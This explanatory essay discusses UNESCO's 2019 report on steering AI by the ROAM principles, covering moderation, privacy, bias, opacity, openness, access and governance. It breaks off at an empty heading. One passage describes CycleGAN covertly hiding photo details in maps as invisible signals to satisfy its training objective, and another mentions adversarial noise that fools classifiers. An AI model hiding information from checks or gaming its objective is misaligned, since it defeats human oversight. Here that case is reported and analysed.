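# UNESCO's 2019 Report "Steering AI and Advanced ICTs for Knowledge Societies"

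## How UNESCO came to apply its internet principles to AI

*Steering AI and Advanced ICTs for Knowledge Societies* (2019) is a 197-page UNESCO study of artificial intelligence (AI) and related information and communication technologies (ICTs), which include computers, networks, software and broadcasting. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, had 193 member states at the time. In the report, Xianhong Hu, Bhanu Neupane, Lucia Flores Echaiz, Prateek Sibal and Macarena Rivera Lam judge AI by four principles that those states had endorsed for the internet in 2015: human Rights, Openness, Accessibility to all and Multi-stakeholder participation (ROAM). UNESCO's Communication and Information Sector produced the report as part of a series on internet freedom, and it also has Chinese, Russian and Spanish editions.

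UNESCO launched the report in Berlin on 27 November 2019, in a one-hour session of the Internet Governance Forum, a yearly UN meeting open to governments, companies, researchers and campaigners. Media Rights Agenda, a Nigerian press-freedom group, reported that Hu presented the main findings. The session record, the Internet Governance Forum's *Formulating Policy Options for Big Data and AI Development* (2019), lists five panellists, none of whom spoke for a government, although the organisers had promised governmental speakers. Participants agreed that policy was lagging behind technology and singled out surveillance as a worry. They also discussed African economies with no national capacity to hold or regulate their own data.

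### The mandate behind the report

UNESCO's constitution gives it the task of promoting "the free flow of ideas by word and image", so it regards itself as the UN agency responsible for defending freedom of expression. Hu, Neupane and colleagues (2019) start from this mandate. Software now ranks search results, recommends videos and removes posts, so UNESCO has an obvious reason to study it.

The other half of the mandate is the "knowledge societies" of the title. For UNESCO these rest on four pillars: free expression, access to information, education, and respect for cultural and linguistic diversity. The phrase is deliberately more ambitious than "information society". When UN members reviewed their digital goals in December 2015, they spoke of moving on to societies that use information for human development as well as creating and spreading it (IISD, 2015). A country with fast broadband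 but poor schools and a censored press would not qualify. The report's preface presents knowledge societies as an aspiration, so the report considers whether AI helps countries move towards them.

Both strands run through the World Summit on the Information Society, a UN summit held in two parts, in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005. The Geneva declaration said that the use of ICTs should respect human rights, including privacy. Governments divided the follow-up into eleven "action lines". UNESCO took on those for access to information, e-learning and e-science, cultural and linguistic diversity, media, and the ethics of the information society. It also helps coordinate all eleven with three other UN bodies. The M in ROAM comes from the Tunis text, which described internet governance as work for governments, companies and civil society, each in its own role. In its account of 2019 for the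 UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development, UNESCO (2019) listed the AI study under the action line on access to information.

### The four principles and the first indicators

In 2013 UNESCO's General Conference, the meeting of all its member states, asked for a study of internet issues. The resulting study, *Keystones to foster inclusive Knowledge Societies*, took 18 months of consultation. A conference called "CONNECTing the Dots" reviewed the draft in Paris on 3 and 4 March 2015 and agreed on a text, UNESCO's *Outcome document* (2015), with 38 "options" for the organisation's future work. These included supporting the ROAM principles and promoting ethical reflection, grounded in human rights, on new and emerging technologies. The second of these later gave UNESCO a basis for its work on AI. The General Conference endorsed the document that November, along with "Internet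 Universality", UNESCO's position that the internet should follow the four ROAM principles.

Moez Chakchouk, who headed the Communication and Information Sector and wrote the report's preface, set out what each letter stands for. According to Chakchouk (2020), in *Understanding UNESCO's Internet universality framework*, the four principles come to this:

- **Rights:** the growth and use of the internet should conform to international human rights law, so that people can exercise their rights fully online. The list runs from free expression and privacy to education, employment and welfare.
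- **Openness:** anyone should be able to build on the internet and use its resources. It should remain one global exchange and not break up into "walled gardens", hence the emphasis on open standards and open access to knowledge.
- **Accessibility to all:** everyone should be able to get online and benefit from it. Connection is only part of this; price, language, disability and the skill to judge information count too.
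- **Multi-stakeholder participation:** governments, companies, technical experts, academics and civil society should all have a part in making internet policy.

It is hard to check whether a country follows principles this broad, so between 2016 and 2018 UNESCO consulted on a set of measures called the ROAM-X indicators. There were 303, including a core set of 109. By Chakchouk's count, 79 of the 303 covered the X, which stands for cross-cutting matters such as gender equality, children, sustainable development, and trust and security. Another 21 described a country's general circumstances, and the rest, about two thirds of the total, covered the four principles themselves. The council of member states that oversees UNESCO's media development programme, known as the IPDC, endorsed the indicators for voluntary use in November 2018.

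According to the accompanying guidance (UNESCO, 2019), the indicators are suited to national self-assessment, not to ranking countries. A country that volunteers sets up an advisory group drawn from the different stakeholders, gathers and analyses data, and tests its findings at a national workshop. Brazil was the first to complete an assessment, which led to advice to create an independent data protection authority. Early work in Kenya found that the laws provided widely for human rights but that implementing them was a problem. UNESCO has since revised the indicators, but the version available in 2019 was designed to assess a country's internet, so anyone who wanted to apply it to AI had to adapt it.

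### UNESCO's turn to AI

UNESCO held several meetings on AI in 2018. One, at that year's Internet Governance Forum, was titled "AI for Human Rights and SDGs: Fostering Multi-stakeholder, Inclusive and Open Approaches" (the SDGs are the UN's Sustainable Development Goals). The title covers the ROAM principles without using the acronym. Another meeting, at the Mozilla Foundation, discussed AI and knowledge societies. In December 2018, participants at a Forum on AI in Africa in Benguerir, Morocco, unanimously adopted a statement calling for an African AI strategy and for "human-centred" AI. UNESCO presented its overall AI plans to member states in January 2019 and held a global conference on AI principles in Paris on 4 March.

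That conference opened the same week as Mobile Learning Week, UNESCO's annual event on technology in education, which drew more than 1,500 people from 140 countries. UNESCO presented a summary of the study there, eight months before publishing it. In Digital Watch's *UNESCO*, a news item on the event, Guy Berger, UNESCO's director for freedom of expression and media development, argued that the ROAM principles could help keep AI from leaving people behind.

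In 2019, the UN Secretary-General's High-Level Panel on Digital Cooperation mentioned in its report, *The Age of Digital Interdependence*, that UNESCO had used the ROAM framework to discuss what AI means for free expression, privacy, equality and participation in public life. UNESCO's description of the Berlin session says the panel recognised the framework for its focus on human rights. But in the sentence that Hu and colleagues quote, the panel notes only that UNESCO used ROAM in this way and doesn't comment on whether other bodies should.

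In a separate line of work, UNESCO's Director-General asked the World Commission on the Ethics of Scientific Knowledge and Technology (COMEST) in August 2018 for a preliminary study of AI ethics. COMEST is an expert advisory body that had already written on robots. Its 15-member working group, which included three outside experts and a member of the Communication and Information Sector, finished the study in February 2019. The study covered education, science, culture, communication, peace, gender and Africa, and recommended a non-binding international instrument.

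In that study, COMEST named ROAM as the second framework to build on, after human rights. UNESCO's *Estudio preliminar sobre un posible instrumento normativo* (2019), the official paper that presented the study to member states, went a little further. It called the principles and their indicators an agreed framework that could help UNESCO decide how to approach the uses, governance and ethics of AI. It also drew on UNESCO's long record in bioethics, including its declarations on the human genome and on genetic data. UNESCO therefore had two traditions to draw on, internet policy and the ethics of science, and Hu and colleagues were writing from the internet policy tradition.

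UNESCO's Executive Board considered the COMEST study in April 2019. It observed that no internationally accepted ethical framework covered all applications of AI, and put the matter on the agenda of the General Conference. In November the Conference decided that it was "timely and relevant" to prepare an international instrument on AI ethics in the form of a recommendation, as quoted in UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting* (2021). Hu and colleagues mention the endorsement in their introduction and date it to 21 November, six days before the Berlin launch.

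### Why an internet framework for AI?

Hu and colleagues argue that AI, though distinct from the internet, developed inside the internet's "ecosystem" and still depends on it. They break AI down into data, algorithms, hardware, connectivity and storage. Much of the data comes from people's activity online. Developers without their own machines need broadband to rent computing power from the cloud, and the public encounters AI mostly through search engines, social media and other platforms. If a few firms and states hold the data and the processors, AI raises the same disputes as the internet over who gets access, at what price, and who makes the rules.

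"Steering AI and Advanced ICTs for Knowledge Societies" also argues for the M in ROAM, multi-stakeholder participation, on the grounds that power over AI is unevenly spread across many centres in government, business, the technical community and civil society. No one of these can steer the technology alone, so all of them need to be involved. ROAM was probably also attractive for practical reasons, since member states had already agreed to it and UNESCO could apply it to AI without negotiating new principles first.

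One objection to applying internet principles to AI is that AI raises questions the internet does not. Suppose a bank trains a credit-scoring model on its own records and runs it on its own computers. A rejected applicant may complain of discrimination or the lack of an explanation, and neither open standards nor cheap broadband would resolve those complaints. COMEST's study includes other such questions, such as whether AI changes what counts as a scientific explanation and how to keep AI under human control in matters of peace and security. The official paper adds that people cannot fully predict the decisions of intelligent machines.

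Hu and colleagues deal with this by broadening the principles. Openness now includes the "black-box" problem, the difficulty of knowing how an AI system reached a decision. Access now covers research, trained people, datasets and specialised chips as well as an internet connection. Rights needs the least change, since human rights law does not depend on any particular technology and the bank's applicant can appeal to it directly. Openness needs the most, because in 2015 it described one shared network, whereas AI consists of many separately owned systems, some of which could do harm in the wrong hands. ROAM therefore seems better suited to identifying whom AI affects and who should take part in decisions about it than to settling whether a given system is acceptable.

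### What the report covers, and what standing it has

The report does not define AI itself but borrows COMEST's description of machines that can imitate "certain functionalities of human intelligence", including perception, learning, reasoning, language and even creative work. (That wording appears in a footnote to the official paper. COMEST's own introduction also allows for machines that might exceed human abilities.) The report uses "AI" in a sense closer to "artificial narrow intelligence", meaning systems that resemble human abilities in limited domains, and for simplicity it sometimes uses "AI" and "algorithmic decision-making" interchangeably. Its opening examples are narrow systems of this kind, used for web search, job matching, film suggestions, credit scores, estimates of whether an offender will reoffend, and the profiles that immigration officials use to decide on visas. The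 report is not about artificial general intelligence, which its glossary describes as a system able to learn and perform across many domains and as not yet achieved.

*Steering AI and Advanced ICTs for Knowledge Societies* rejects technological determinism, the belief that technology follows its own internal logic and that society has to adapt to the results. The word "steering" reflects the report's view that people shape AI through laws, markets and design choices, and could shape it differently. The report avoids the phrase "Fourth Industrial Revolution" partly for this reason, citing Tim Unwin, a UNESCO chairholder and one of its peer reviewers, who considers the idea both determinist and gender-biased.

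"Steering AI and Advanced ICTs for Knowledge Societies" relies on available data and secondary research, much of it about places already advanced in AI. It states that it "is not a global review of AI" and suggests that its examples can alert other regions to what may be coming. That is a reasonable use of the examples, but it makes many of the warnings extrapolations. A problem with content moderation or facial recognition in a rich country may take another form where the laws, languages and companies are different.

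A notice at the front of the report attributes its ideas and opinions to the authors and adds that they "do not commit the Organization". This is legally true but a little misleading in practice, because Hu and Sibal both appeared for UNESCO at the launch, an Assistant Director-General wrote the preface, and within weeks UNESCO was citing "its study" to the UN in its own advocacy. Governments could fairly read the report as a guide to the thinking of one UNESCO department, but not as something they had agreed to.

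The same goes for the report's advice, which it labels "options for action". The preface offers these as "inspiration" for states, companies, academics, the technical community and civil society. A UNESCO Recommendation, by contrast, follows a formal procedure. The General Conference decides that one is needed, experts draft it, member states comment, government representatives negotiate the final wording, and the Conference adopts it. Unlike a convention, which binds the states that ratify it, a Recommendation is not binding, but it sets out principles and norms in the name of the member states and comes with a reporting mechanism. The instrument ordered in November 2019 went through this procedure and was adopted two years later. The 38 options of 2015, from which the report took its format, also had more authority than the report's advice because the General Conference endorsed them. They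 were addressed to UNESCO itself, while the 2019 options are addressed to almost everyone and carry only the authority of the report's five authors.

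## What the report says about human rights and openness

The report's first two chapters apply the ROAM principles of human rights and openness to AI. Chapter 1 covers the rights closest to UNESCO's mandate: free expression, privacy, journalism and equality. Chapter 2 covers open research, open data and the black-box problem. Both chapters end with options for action, including seven for states in Chapter 1 and three in Chapter 2, but these options do not always match the findings.

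### Personalised feeds and automated moderation

International human rights law lets governments restrict what people express, by law and for reasons such as public order, but not what opinions they hold. UNESCO's report draws on an argument by David Kaye, then the UN Special Rapporteur on freedom of expression, that a right to hold an opinion implies a right to form one without undue coercion. Search engines and social media use browsing history, location and past clicks to choose what each user sees, so two people who type the same query can get different results. The report warns that this could narrow the range of views people meet ("filter bubbles") and confirm the ones they already have ("echo chambers").

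The report offers little evidence about the effects of echo chambers. It cites definitions and warnings, including one from Bill Gates, and concedes that choosing what people read does not automatically determine what they think. It also asks academics to study the "possible effects" of echo chambers, which suggests that the harm was still a hypothesis. None of its options for states deals directly with personalised feeds. The closest is for governments to stop anyone from exploiting algorithms to impede free elections. This option follows a discussion of Cambridge Analytica, a firm that used personal data to aim political messages at selected voters. The report's practical remedy is for companies to let users switch personalisation off and order content by other criteria.

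The report gives more evidence on moderation. Platforms use AI to find and remove posts because there are too many for people to check, and because looking at child abuse and killings all day harms the people who do it. According to the report, AI identified 95 per cent of the 300,000 accounts that Twitter removed for promoting terrorism in the first half of 2017. Facebook gave a figure of 99 per cent for terrorist content in 2018. These percentages measure how much of the removed material the software found, not how many removals were mistakes.

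The report gives examples of mistakes but no error rates. YouTube's system for detecting terrorist propaganda took down videos in which journalists and campaigners had documented alleged war crimes. A Palestinian man posted a photograph of himself with "good morning" written in Arabic. Facebook's software translated this as "attack them" in Hebrew, Israeli forces arrested him, and Facebook later apologised. This was a translation error rather than a moderation error, but it illustrates the report's wider point that language software worked less well outside English. Two other examples are weaker evidence of software error. The report leaves open whether software or an employee removed a picture of a 500-year-old statue from Facebook, and it blames human error for the removal of the "napalm girl" photograph from the Vietnam War after an algorithm flagged it.

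The statement that software could not tell a sarcastic reply to hate speech from actual hate speech is dated. It comes from 2018 and describes much simpler language systems than those of 2026. The report's warning about legal liability is less dated, because it concerns incentives and doesn't depend on how accurate the software is.

The report advises states to be aware that making platforms liable for their users' posts may encourage the platforms to overuse AI in moderation. A platform risks a penalty if it leaves up an unlawful post, but loses very little if it removes a lawful one, because it acts under its own terms of service and the user will find it hard to appeal to a court. If the penalty were 100 times the platform's loss from a wrongly deleted post, the platform would be better off deleting anything with more than about a 1 per cent chance of being unlawful, including many posts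 that are almost certainly legal. Better software would leave fewer posts in doubt, but the platform would still have a reason to delete those. Governments can therefore get legal speech removed without having to defend the decision before a judge.

The report suggests prosecuting the people who produce harmful content and teaching audiences media literacy, "rather than putting exclusive focus" on the platforms. But prosecution is slow, and many of these people are anonymous or live abroad, which is presumably why governments turned to platforms. The report offers little on the opposite problem, in which platforms face no liability and remove too little.

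The protections the report recommends for users mostly follow the Santa Clara Principles, which campaigners and academics proposed in 2018. Companies should publish the number of removals, tell each user the reason and offer an appeal. The report usefully adds that companies should also publish how often human moderators overrule the AI.

People also use the technology to silence journalists. Reporters at ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, bought 10,000 retweets for $45 to show how cheaply anyone could organise a pile-on. Rana Ayyub, an investigative journalist in India, restricted what she discussed online after someone put her face into a pornographic video. The report advises states to address such attacks and to support the UN plan on the safety of journalists.

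### Privacy when data sets combine

The report argues that removing names from data is not enough to protect privacy, though organisations have long relied on it. Details that seem harmless separately can identify a person when combined. One online tracking profile, which contained no name, described a man in the construction business, aged 35 to 54, who owned his home in a small town, had a degree and no children, and worked in management. A town of 5,000 adults might have 1,000 men in that age range, 40 of them in construction, and only one or two who fit the rest of the description. AI can do this kind of matching on a huge scale, and can also infer things that people never disclosed, such as their health, religion or sexuality. A law that covers only "personal" data therefore protects people less than it seems to.

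The report draws on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's idea of contextual integrity for a better account of privacy. On this view, people share information under the norms of a particular setting, and a breach happens when the information moves in a way those norms don't allow, regardless of whether it was "public" or "sensitive" to begin with. For example, a patient tells a doctor about an illness in confidence. If an AI system takes over the doctor's role, the same duty of confidence applies to it, and a company that passes medical readings from a wearable device to a third party breaks that duty.

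Contextual integrity also helps with a case described elsewhere in the report, in which shopping malls in Calgary used facial recognition software to track shoppers' age and gender without asking for their explicit consent. People in a mall expect other shoppers to see them, but they do not expect software to study them. A simple test of public versus private would miss this problem because the shoppers were in a public place. The report acknowledges that it is much harder to extend such norms to firms that handle the data later and never dealt with the person. It says there is some promise in technical measures such as federated learning, in which a phone improves a shared model locally and sends back a small update instead of the raw data.

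None of the seven options for states mentions privacy or data protection. Governments would have to infer the need for them from the general advice to regulate AI in line with human rights. The omission matters more because Chapter 2 advises states to create open repositories of publicly owned data but puts its call for privacy safeguards on open data under the heading for companies. The same chapter illustrates the risk with a programmer who copied 40,000 profiles from the dating site Tinder to train image-recognition software.

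### How bias gets in

The report follows the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* in defining wrongful discrimination as a relative disadvantage that falls on people because they belong to a group. This discrimination can be unintentional. For example, a lender that scores everyone by their mobile phone use gives lower scores to women in communities where few women own a phone.

Following the legal scholars Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst, the report lists the points at which bias can enter a system. Some are choices programmers make, such as the target variable (the thing to predict) and its labels. These are easy to define for a spam filter, because an email either is spam or isn't, but a hiring program needs a definition of a good employee. If a firm defines one by unbroken years of service, the program will mark down people who took time off to raise children. Programmers also select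 which features of each person the system will consider, and may leave out details that matter more for one group than another. The report adds "masking", where someone who wants to discriminate deliberately biases these choices and uses the computer's apparent neutrality to hide it.

Other problems come from the data. Amazon trained a hiring program on ten years of résumés, and it learned to give lower ratings to résumés with phrases like "women's chess club captain". A data set can also leave people out, as phone records leave out people without phones. Including everyone may not be enough, since an accurate record of who is in prison or who has the top jobs will reproduce the inequalities behind it. The report suggests that a deliberately corrected data set might give fairer results. Removing race from the data may not work either, because income or shopping habits can act as a proxy for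 it. Correlations can also mislead. An insurer may infer that someone has a bad diet because they looked up deep fat fryers to buy as a gift. Feedback loops are another problem. A city that locates potholes using the phones in people's cars will repair the streets where more people have phones and cars, and its data will not show other streets getting worse.

The best-known study that the report cites on equality is *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), which tested three commercial systems that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The test used a new set of faces balanced by gender and skin type. Error rates reached 34.7 per cent for darker-skinned women, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing, and never went above 0.8 per cent for lighter-skinned men.

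An overall accuracy figure can hide a gap of this size. If a system with those two error rates were tested on 900 lighter-skinned men and 100 darker-skinned women, it would make about 7 mistakes on the men and 35 on the women, giving an overall accuracy of nearly 96 per cent. With 500 people from each group, it would make about 178 mistakes and its accuracy would fall to 82 per cent. The actual products also had fairly high overall accuracy. AI News (2019) gave Microsoft's as 93.7 per cent, although the system misclassified 21 per cent of darker-skinned women and, according to the project's web page, MIT Media Lab's *Gender Shades*, none of the lighter-skinned men.

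The report makes a mistake about the cause of the errors. It describes two older collections of faces, 79.6 and 86.2 per cent of them lighter-skinned, as data used to train facial recognition, and calls the errors a "direct consequence". Buolamwini and Gebru present these collections as benchmarks, which developers use to measure performance. A skewed benchmark explains how developers could miss the gap, but identifying its cause would require knowing what data the companies used to train their systems. *Robustness Disparities in Commercial Face Detection* (2021) later found a smaller gap on a different task, detecting faces in degraded images, with error scores of 8.5 per cent for lighter skin and 9.7 per cent for darker skin.

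The report advises states to check whether existing discrimination law gives individuals a remedy against algorithms. This is sensible, but an individual sees only one wrong answer, and a pattern shows only when results are compared across groups. The report makes this point when it calls for data on the consequences of automated decisions. However, its options for states do not include collecting such data or requiring companies to do so.

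### Two kinds of black box

Chapter 2 gives two reasons why people may be unable to follow an AI system's decision. The first is complexity. A deep neural network passes numbers through many layers of simple units, and training adjusts the strength of the links between them. No single unit contains a step of the reasoning, so an engineer can see every number and still not have an explanation. The second is dimensionality, which the report illustrates with support vector machines, programs that classify cases by finding a boundary between them. The boundary is a line with two variables and a surface with three, but nobody can picture it with fifty. This second reason seems weaker. A flat boundary amounts to one weight per variable, which anyone can read off a list. The boundary becomes hard to understand when it also curves, and that is a problem of complexity.

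The report's main legal example is the case of Eric Loomis, who pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. At sentencing, the judge had a report from COMPAS, a commercial program that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending from one to ten. It rated Loomis as high-risk on all three of its scales. The judge cited the score, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record in ruling out probation, and sentenced him to six years in prison and five of supervision. Loomis argued that he could not challenge the score because the company kept its method secret.

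The report leaves out how the case ended. The Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) records that the sentencing judge later said the sentence would have been the same without the score. The court upheld the sentence because other factors supported it and the score had not been decisive. It also ruled that judges may not use such scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and required five written warnings on reports that contain them. A comment in the *Harvard Law Review*, *State v. Loomis* (2017), argues that the warnings are unlikely to help, since judges can't tell how far to discount a tool whose method they can't examine. It favors excluding tools with secret methods, or restricting them until more studies are available. It also notes that the evidence of racial bias in COMPAS, which the report treats as established, was in dispute.

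COMPAS was opaque because its method was a trade secret. A legislature can end that secrecy by requiring disclosure. The report advises states to set guidelines for transparency in automated decisions, including their own, which would address secrecy but couldn't make a neural network intelligible. The report points instead to research such as ProtoDash, a method that picks out the past cases with the most influence on a model's predictions, so that a loan officer could use them to explain a refusal. It acknowledges that many such proposals were "still far from fruition".

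The report's example of a system that cheats is CycleGAN, which researchers at Stanford and Google trained to turn aerial photographs into street maps and back. The report wrongly says that CycleGAN scored well by skipping the map and producing the second photograph directly from the first. In *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) used two networks, F and G. F turns a photograph x into a map F(x), and G turns the map back into a photograph G(F(x)). Training penalises any difference between G(F(x)) and x, and another network checks that the maps look like real maps.

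Many photographs fit the same map, since a map doesn't show the colour of a roof or the position of every tree. F produced maps, but it also encoded the missing details in them as tiny variations in colour that people cannot see. In one case a pattern of black dots on a white roof reappeared perfectly in the recovered photograph, although that part of the map looked solid grey. Chu and colleagues revealed the hidden details by boosting the contrast of the maps and by adding noise. A change of about 3 levels out of 256, or ordinary JPEG compression, was enough to spoil the recovered photograph.

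The true story is in one way more worrying than the report's version, since anyone would notice a missing map, but these maps looked fine and still broke the intended rules. It is a poor example of an impenetrable black box, however, because the researchers worked out what the system was doing by experimenting on it.

### Open research, then and now

The report is optimistic about openness in AI research. Scientists were publishing about 60,000 AI papers a year, and more than 3,000 people had signed a petition to boycott an AI journal that was not open access. Google had released TensorFlow, its software for building neural networks, for anyone to use. Companies also had selfish reasons to publish, since doing so attracted talented staff and helped make their tools the industry standard. The report adds that over 70 per cent of recent corporate AI research in the US appeared as conference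 papers, but that figure doesn't cover work that companies never published. It does note that firms "may limit sharing" to keep a lead over competitors.

Openness also helps people with bad intentions. Someone who understands an image classifier can add faint noise to a picture of a panda so that the software labels it a gibbon, and a similar trick on a road sign could make a self-driving car crash. The report therefore discusses three ways to limit openness, taken from *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018). Researchers could assess the risks of sensitive work before publishing it. A central provider could let customers use a system without seeing how it works. Researchers could also share results only with organisations they trust.

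Brundage and colleagues put these forward as questions for further study, and asked whether risk assessments might be premature. They also warned companies not to use fear of misuse as an excuse for secrecy when the real motive is competition. The report raises the related concern that a small group would control the knowledge. It still concludes that the risk "can be mitigated without sacrificing the wider benefits" of openness, but nothing in the chapter establishes this. *The tension between openness and prudence in AI research* (2019), published a month earlier, was more careful. It accepted that some trade-off might remain, and called for recognised institutions to govern decisions about publication. The report's three options for states cover open repositories, transparency guidelines and more AI training at universities, but do not mention misuse. The report leaves the work on safer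 publishing to UNESCO and similar bodies.

By late 2026 the leading companies had moved far from the openness the report describes. The strongest models are closed, meaning customers send requests to a company's servers and never receive the model itself. Companies adopted this central-provider arrangement at least partly for commercial reasons. OpenAI, which the report names as a consortium founded to keep AI research open, now works this way. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, still exist but have become politically contentious. US officials have alleged that Chinese developers built such models by distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported fears that a crackdown would also hit models developed independently. An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that the Chinese advances "are not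 an argument against openness".

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods. One shouldn't read too much into this, since computer security researchers routinely keep a flaw quiet until there has been time to fix it, and Anthropic had recently published other work on cryptography. But the statement does not name the vulnerable algorithms, and two companies, in consultation with one government, decided what everyone else could know.

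## What the report says about access, shared governance, gender and Africa

Published AI research helps a country only if the country has people who can understand it, data to train systems on and computers to run them. Chapter 3 of the report covers access to all of these. Chapter 4 discusses who should take part in governing AI, and Chapters 5 and 6 cover UNESCO's two global priorities, gender equality and Africa.

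### Four kinds of access

The authors borrow a list of four elements from the publisher Elsevier: research, skilled people, training data, and connectivity with hardware.

A few places dominated AI research. Europe published 28 per cent of the AI papers in Scopus, a large database of academic work, in 2017. European authors were cited about as often as the world average, and American authors 83 per cent more often. The United States and China supplied more than 70 per cent of the papers submitted to a leading AI conference in 2018. By 2026, however, China led in both publications and share of citations, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. The UNESCO report acknowledges that its sources mostly cover developed countries, so it says little about research in the poorest ones except that not much of it appears.

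Estimates of the number of AI experts worldwide ranged from 10,000 to 300,000. This thirtyfold range suggests that people defined "expert" differently, which makes the shortage hard to measure. The report is more convincing when it says that high salaries draw experts from poor countries to rich ones and from universities to companies. Some universities then struggle to keep enough researchers to teach the next generation.

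Data differs from oil, its usual comparison, because one person's use of it leaves just as much for everyone else. The companies that collect data still have reasons to keep it to themselves, and new firms find it hard to compete without it. The report's answer is the data commons, a shared and openly usable collection, and it takes a six-layer model of one from researchers at the Berkman Klein Center. Suppose several hospitals want to pool their X-rays:

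- **Narrow commons:** they need somewhere to store the files (the technical layer), the images themselves (the data layer), and common formats and labels, so that "fracture" means the same thing in every hospital.
- **Broad commons:** they also need working arrangements between the hospitals, rules on matters such as patients' privacy, and people with the skills to maintain the collection and use it.

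Under the model, putting files online isn't enough, because it doesn't ensure that the contents represent everyone. ImageNet, one of the report's examples, had over 14 million images but arranged them by categories from WordNet, a database of English words. The report warns only in general terms that "geographical and other biases" may make such collections less useful elsewhere.

The report explains why ordinary processors are poorly suited to machine learning. Training adjusts a model repeatedly to reduce its error until no further reduction can be found. Each step is simple, but there are a great many of them, and graphics processors handle large numbers of simple calculations well. Using optimised hardware, IBM trained a model on four billion advertising examples in 91.5 seconds, compared with 70 minutes for the previous best.

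Developers can rent such machines through the cloud, so the report calls affordable broadband "a partial work-around". It doesn't connect this to Chapter 6's warning that African countries could become wholly dependent importers of AI, though renting every processor from a foreign company is one way that could happen.

The report gives states six options for improving access: supporting university research, encouraging coding skills, keeping broadband affordable and free of shutdowns, widening access to AI hardware, collecting figures on AI education, and making sure courses are available in several languages. The hardware option is the most specific, since it suggests funding and shared computing centres that allocate time by need. None of the six covers training data. Chapter 2 partly fills this gap with advice on open repositories, but the report leaves data commons mainly to academics,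 civil society and UNESCO, which hold little of the data that companies collect.

The World Bank's *Strengthening AI Foundations* (2025) has a similar list, the "four Cs" of connectivity, compute, context and competency. It separates computing power from internet access, which seems better, because a country can have good broadband but no AI processors.

### Two faulty measurements

The report uses international trade in "semiconductor devices" as a proxy for access to AI hardware, and cites Africa's share of imports, only 0.90 per cent, as evidence of a wide disparity. But this is the wrong customs category. In the World Customs Organization's *Harmonized System*, heading 8541 covers diodes, transistors, solar cells, light-emitting diodes (LEDs) and piezo-electric crystals. Processors come under heading 8542, which covers integrated circuits. The error is visible in the report's own footnote,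 which lists diodes and photovoltaic devices.

Solar cells and LEDs made up about 57 per cent of trade in semiconductor devices, the category the report used, in 2022. The trade-data site OEC puts trade in these products at $88.6 billion (*Photosensitive/photovoltaic/LED semiconductor devices*) and trade in the whole category at $156 billion (*Semiconductor Devices*). World imports of integrated circuits were $1.16 trillion that year, according to TrendEconomy's *World Merchandise Exports and Imports by Commodity (HS)*, more than seven times the total for semiconductor devices.

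The proxy could also rise for reasons unrelated to computing. Semafor's *African solar panel imports from China hit record high* (2025) reported that African imports of Chinese solar panels rose 60 per cent in a year. If panels made up half of Africa's imports in the category, that increase alone would raise the total by 30 per cent. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* now offers a better method, with a database that combines customs and production data to estimate where AI chips are.

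The report's conclusion was probably still right. Only 32 countries host data centres powerful enough for advanced AI development, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from ITU, the UN telecommunications agency. More than 150 countries have no such data centres, and Africa and South America have almost none.

The second error concerns women's access to the internet. The report gives a gender gap of 11.6 per cent for 2017 and explains that the proportion of women online was "about 12 percentage points less" than that of men. But the agency defines the gap as the difference between the two rates divided by the male rate. The figures in ITU's *ICT Facts and Figures 2017* (2017) show how much this matters:

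| 2017 | Men online | Women online | Difference in points | Gap relative to men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 50.9% | 44.9% | 6.0 | 11.6% |
| Africa | 24.9% | 18.6% | 6.3 | 25.3% |
| Least developed countries | 21.0% | 14.1% | 6.9 | 32.9% |

The actual difference worldwide was 6 points, half of what the report states. African women were a quarter less likely than African men to be online, but in percentage points Africa's gap looks almost the same as the rest of the world's. ITU's *Data show a lack of progress in closing the gender gap* (2025) reports that 77 per cent of men and 71 per cent of women used the internet by 2025. The difference is still 6 points, but the relative gap is now about 8 per cent because many more people of both sexes are online. The ITU found no progress in closing the relative gap since 2019.

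### Decisions that are easy to correct

The fourth chapter draws on an argument that David Collingridge, a scholar of technology policy, made in 1980. People know far more about how to build things than about how those things will change society. The report's example is the green revolution, which achieved its technical aim of high-yielding seeds but not its social aim of ending hunger. If nobody can foresee the effects of a technology, it is risky to pick the option with the best forecast and commit to it. Collingridge preferred options that people could correct once they discovered a mistake. The report gives four tests:

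- Monitoring should be cheap and good enough to reveal unexpected effects quickly.
- Mistakes should cost little.
- People should be able to respond soon after they find a problem.
- The remedy should be cheap. This favours options with low fixed costs, even if each use then costs more.

Suppose a welfare ministry wants software to screen one million benefit claims a year for five years (the figures here are invented). It can buy a system for $6 million and run it for $1 a claim, or rent one for $2.50 a claim with no upfront payment.

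| | Buy | Rent |
|---|---|---|
| The system works for five years | $11 million | $12.5 million |
| The ministry scraps it after one year | $7 million | $2.5 million |

Buying saves $1.5 million if all goes well, but renting saves $4.5 million if officials scrap the system after a year. Renting therefore costs less on average when the chance of scrapping it is above 25 per cent. Officials who have already spent $6 million may also be slow to admit that they bought a bad system.

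But these sums don't include the harm to claimants. A rented system that wrongly rejects people harms them as much as a bought one, and its errors may be harder to find if the supplier keeps the software on its own servers. A rented system is cheaper to stop using because its fixed cost is low, but only once someone notices that something is wrong.

This is roughly how the report argues from the Collingridge dilemma to multi-stakeholder governance. Rejected claimants, and the charities that advise them, may learn of a fault well before the ministry does. Involving several groups also makes it harder for any one of them, such as a security ministry or a company that profits from personal data, to write the rules for its own benefit.

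It is possible to accept Collingridge's argument and still doubt this last step.

A well-staffed regulator with the right to inspect systems could do much of the monitoring. A forum with dozens of members may also take longer to reverse a decision than a minister would, which counts against it on the third test.

### Who takes part, and on what terms

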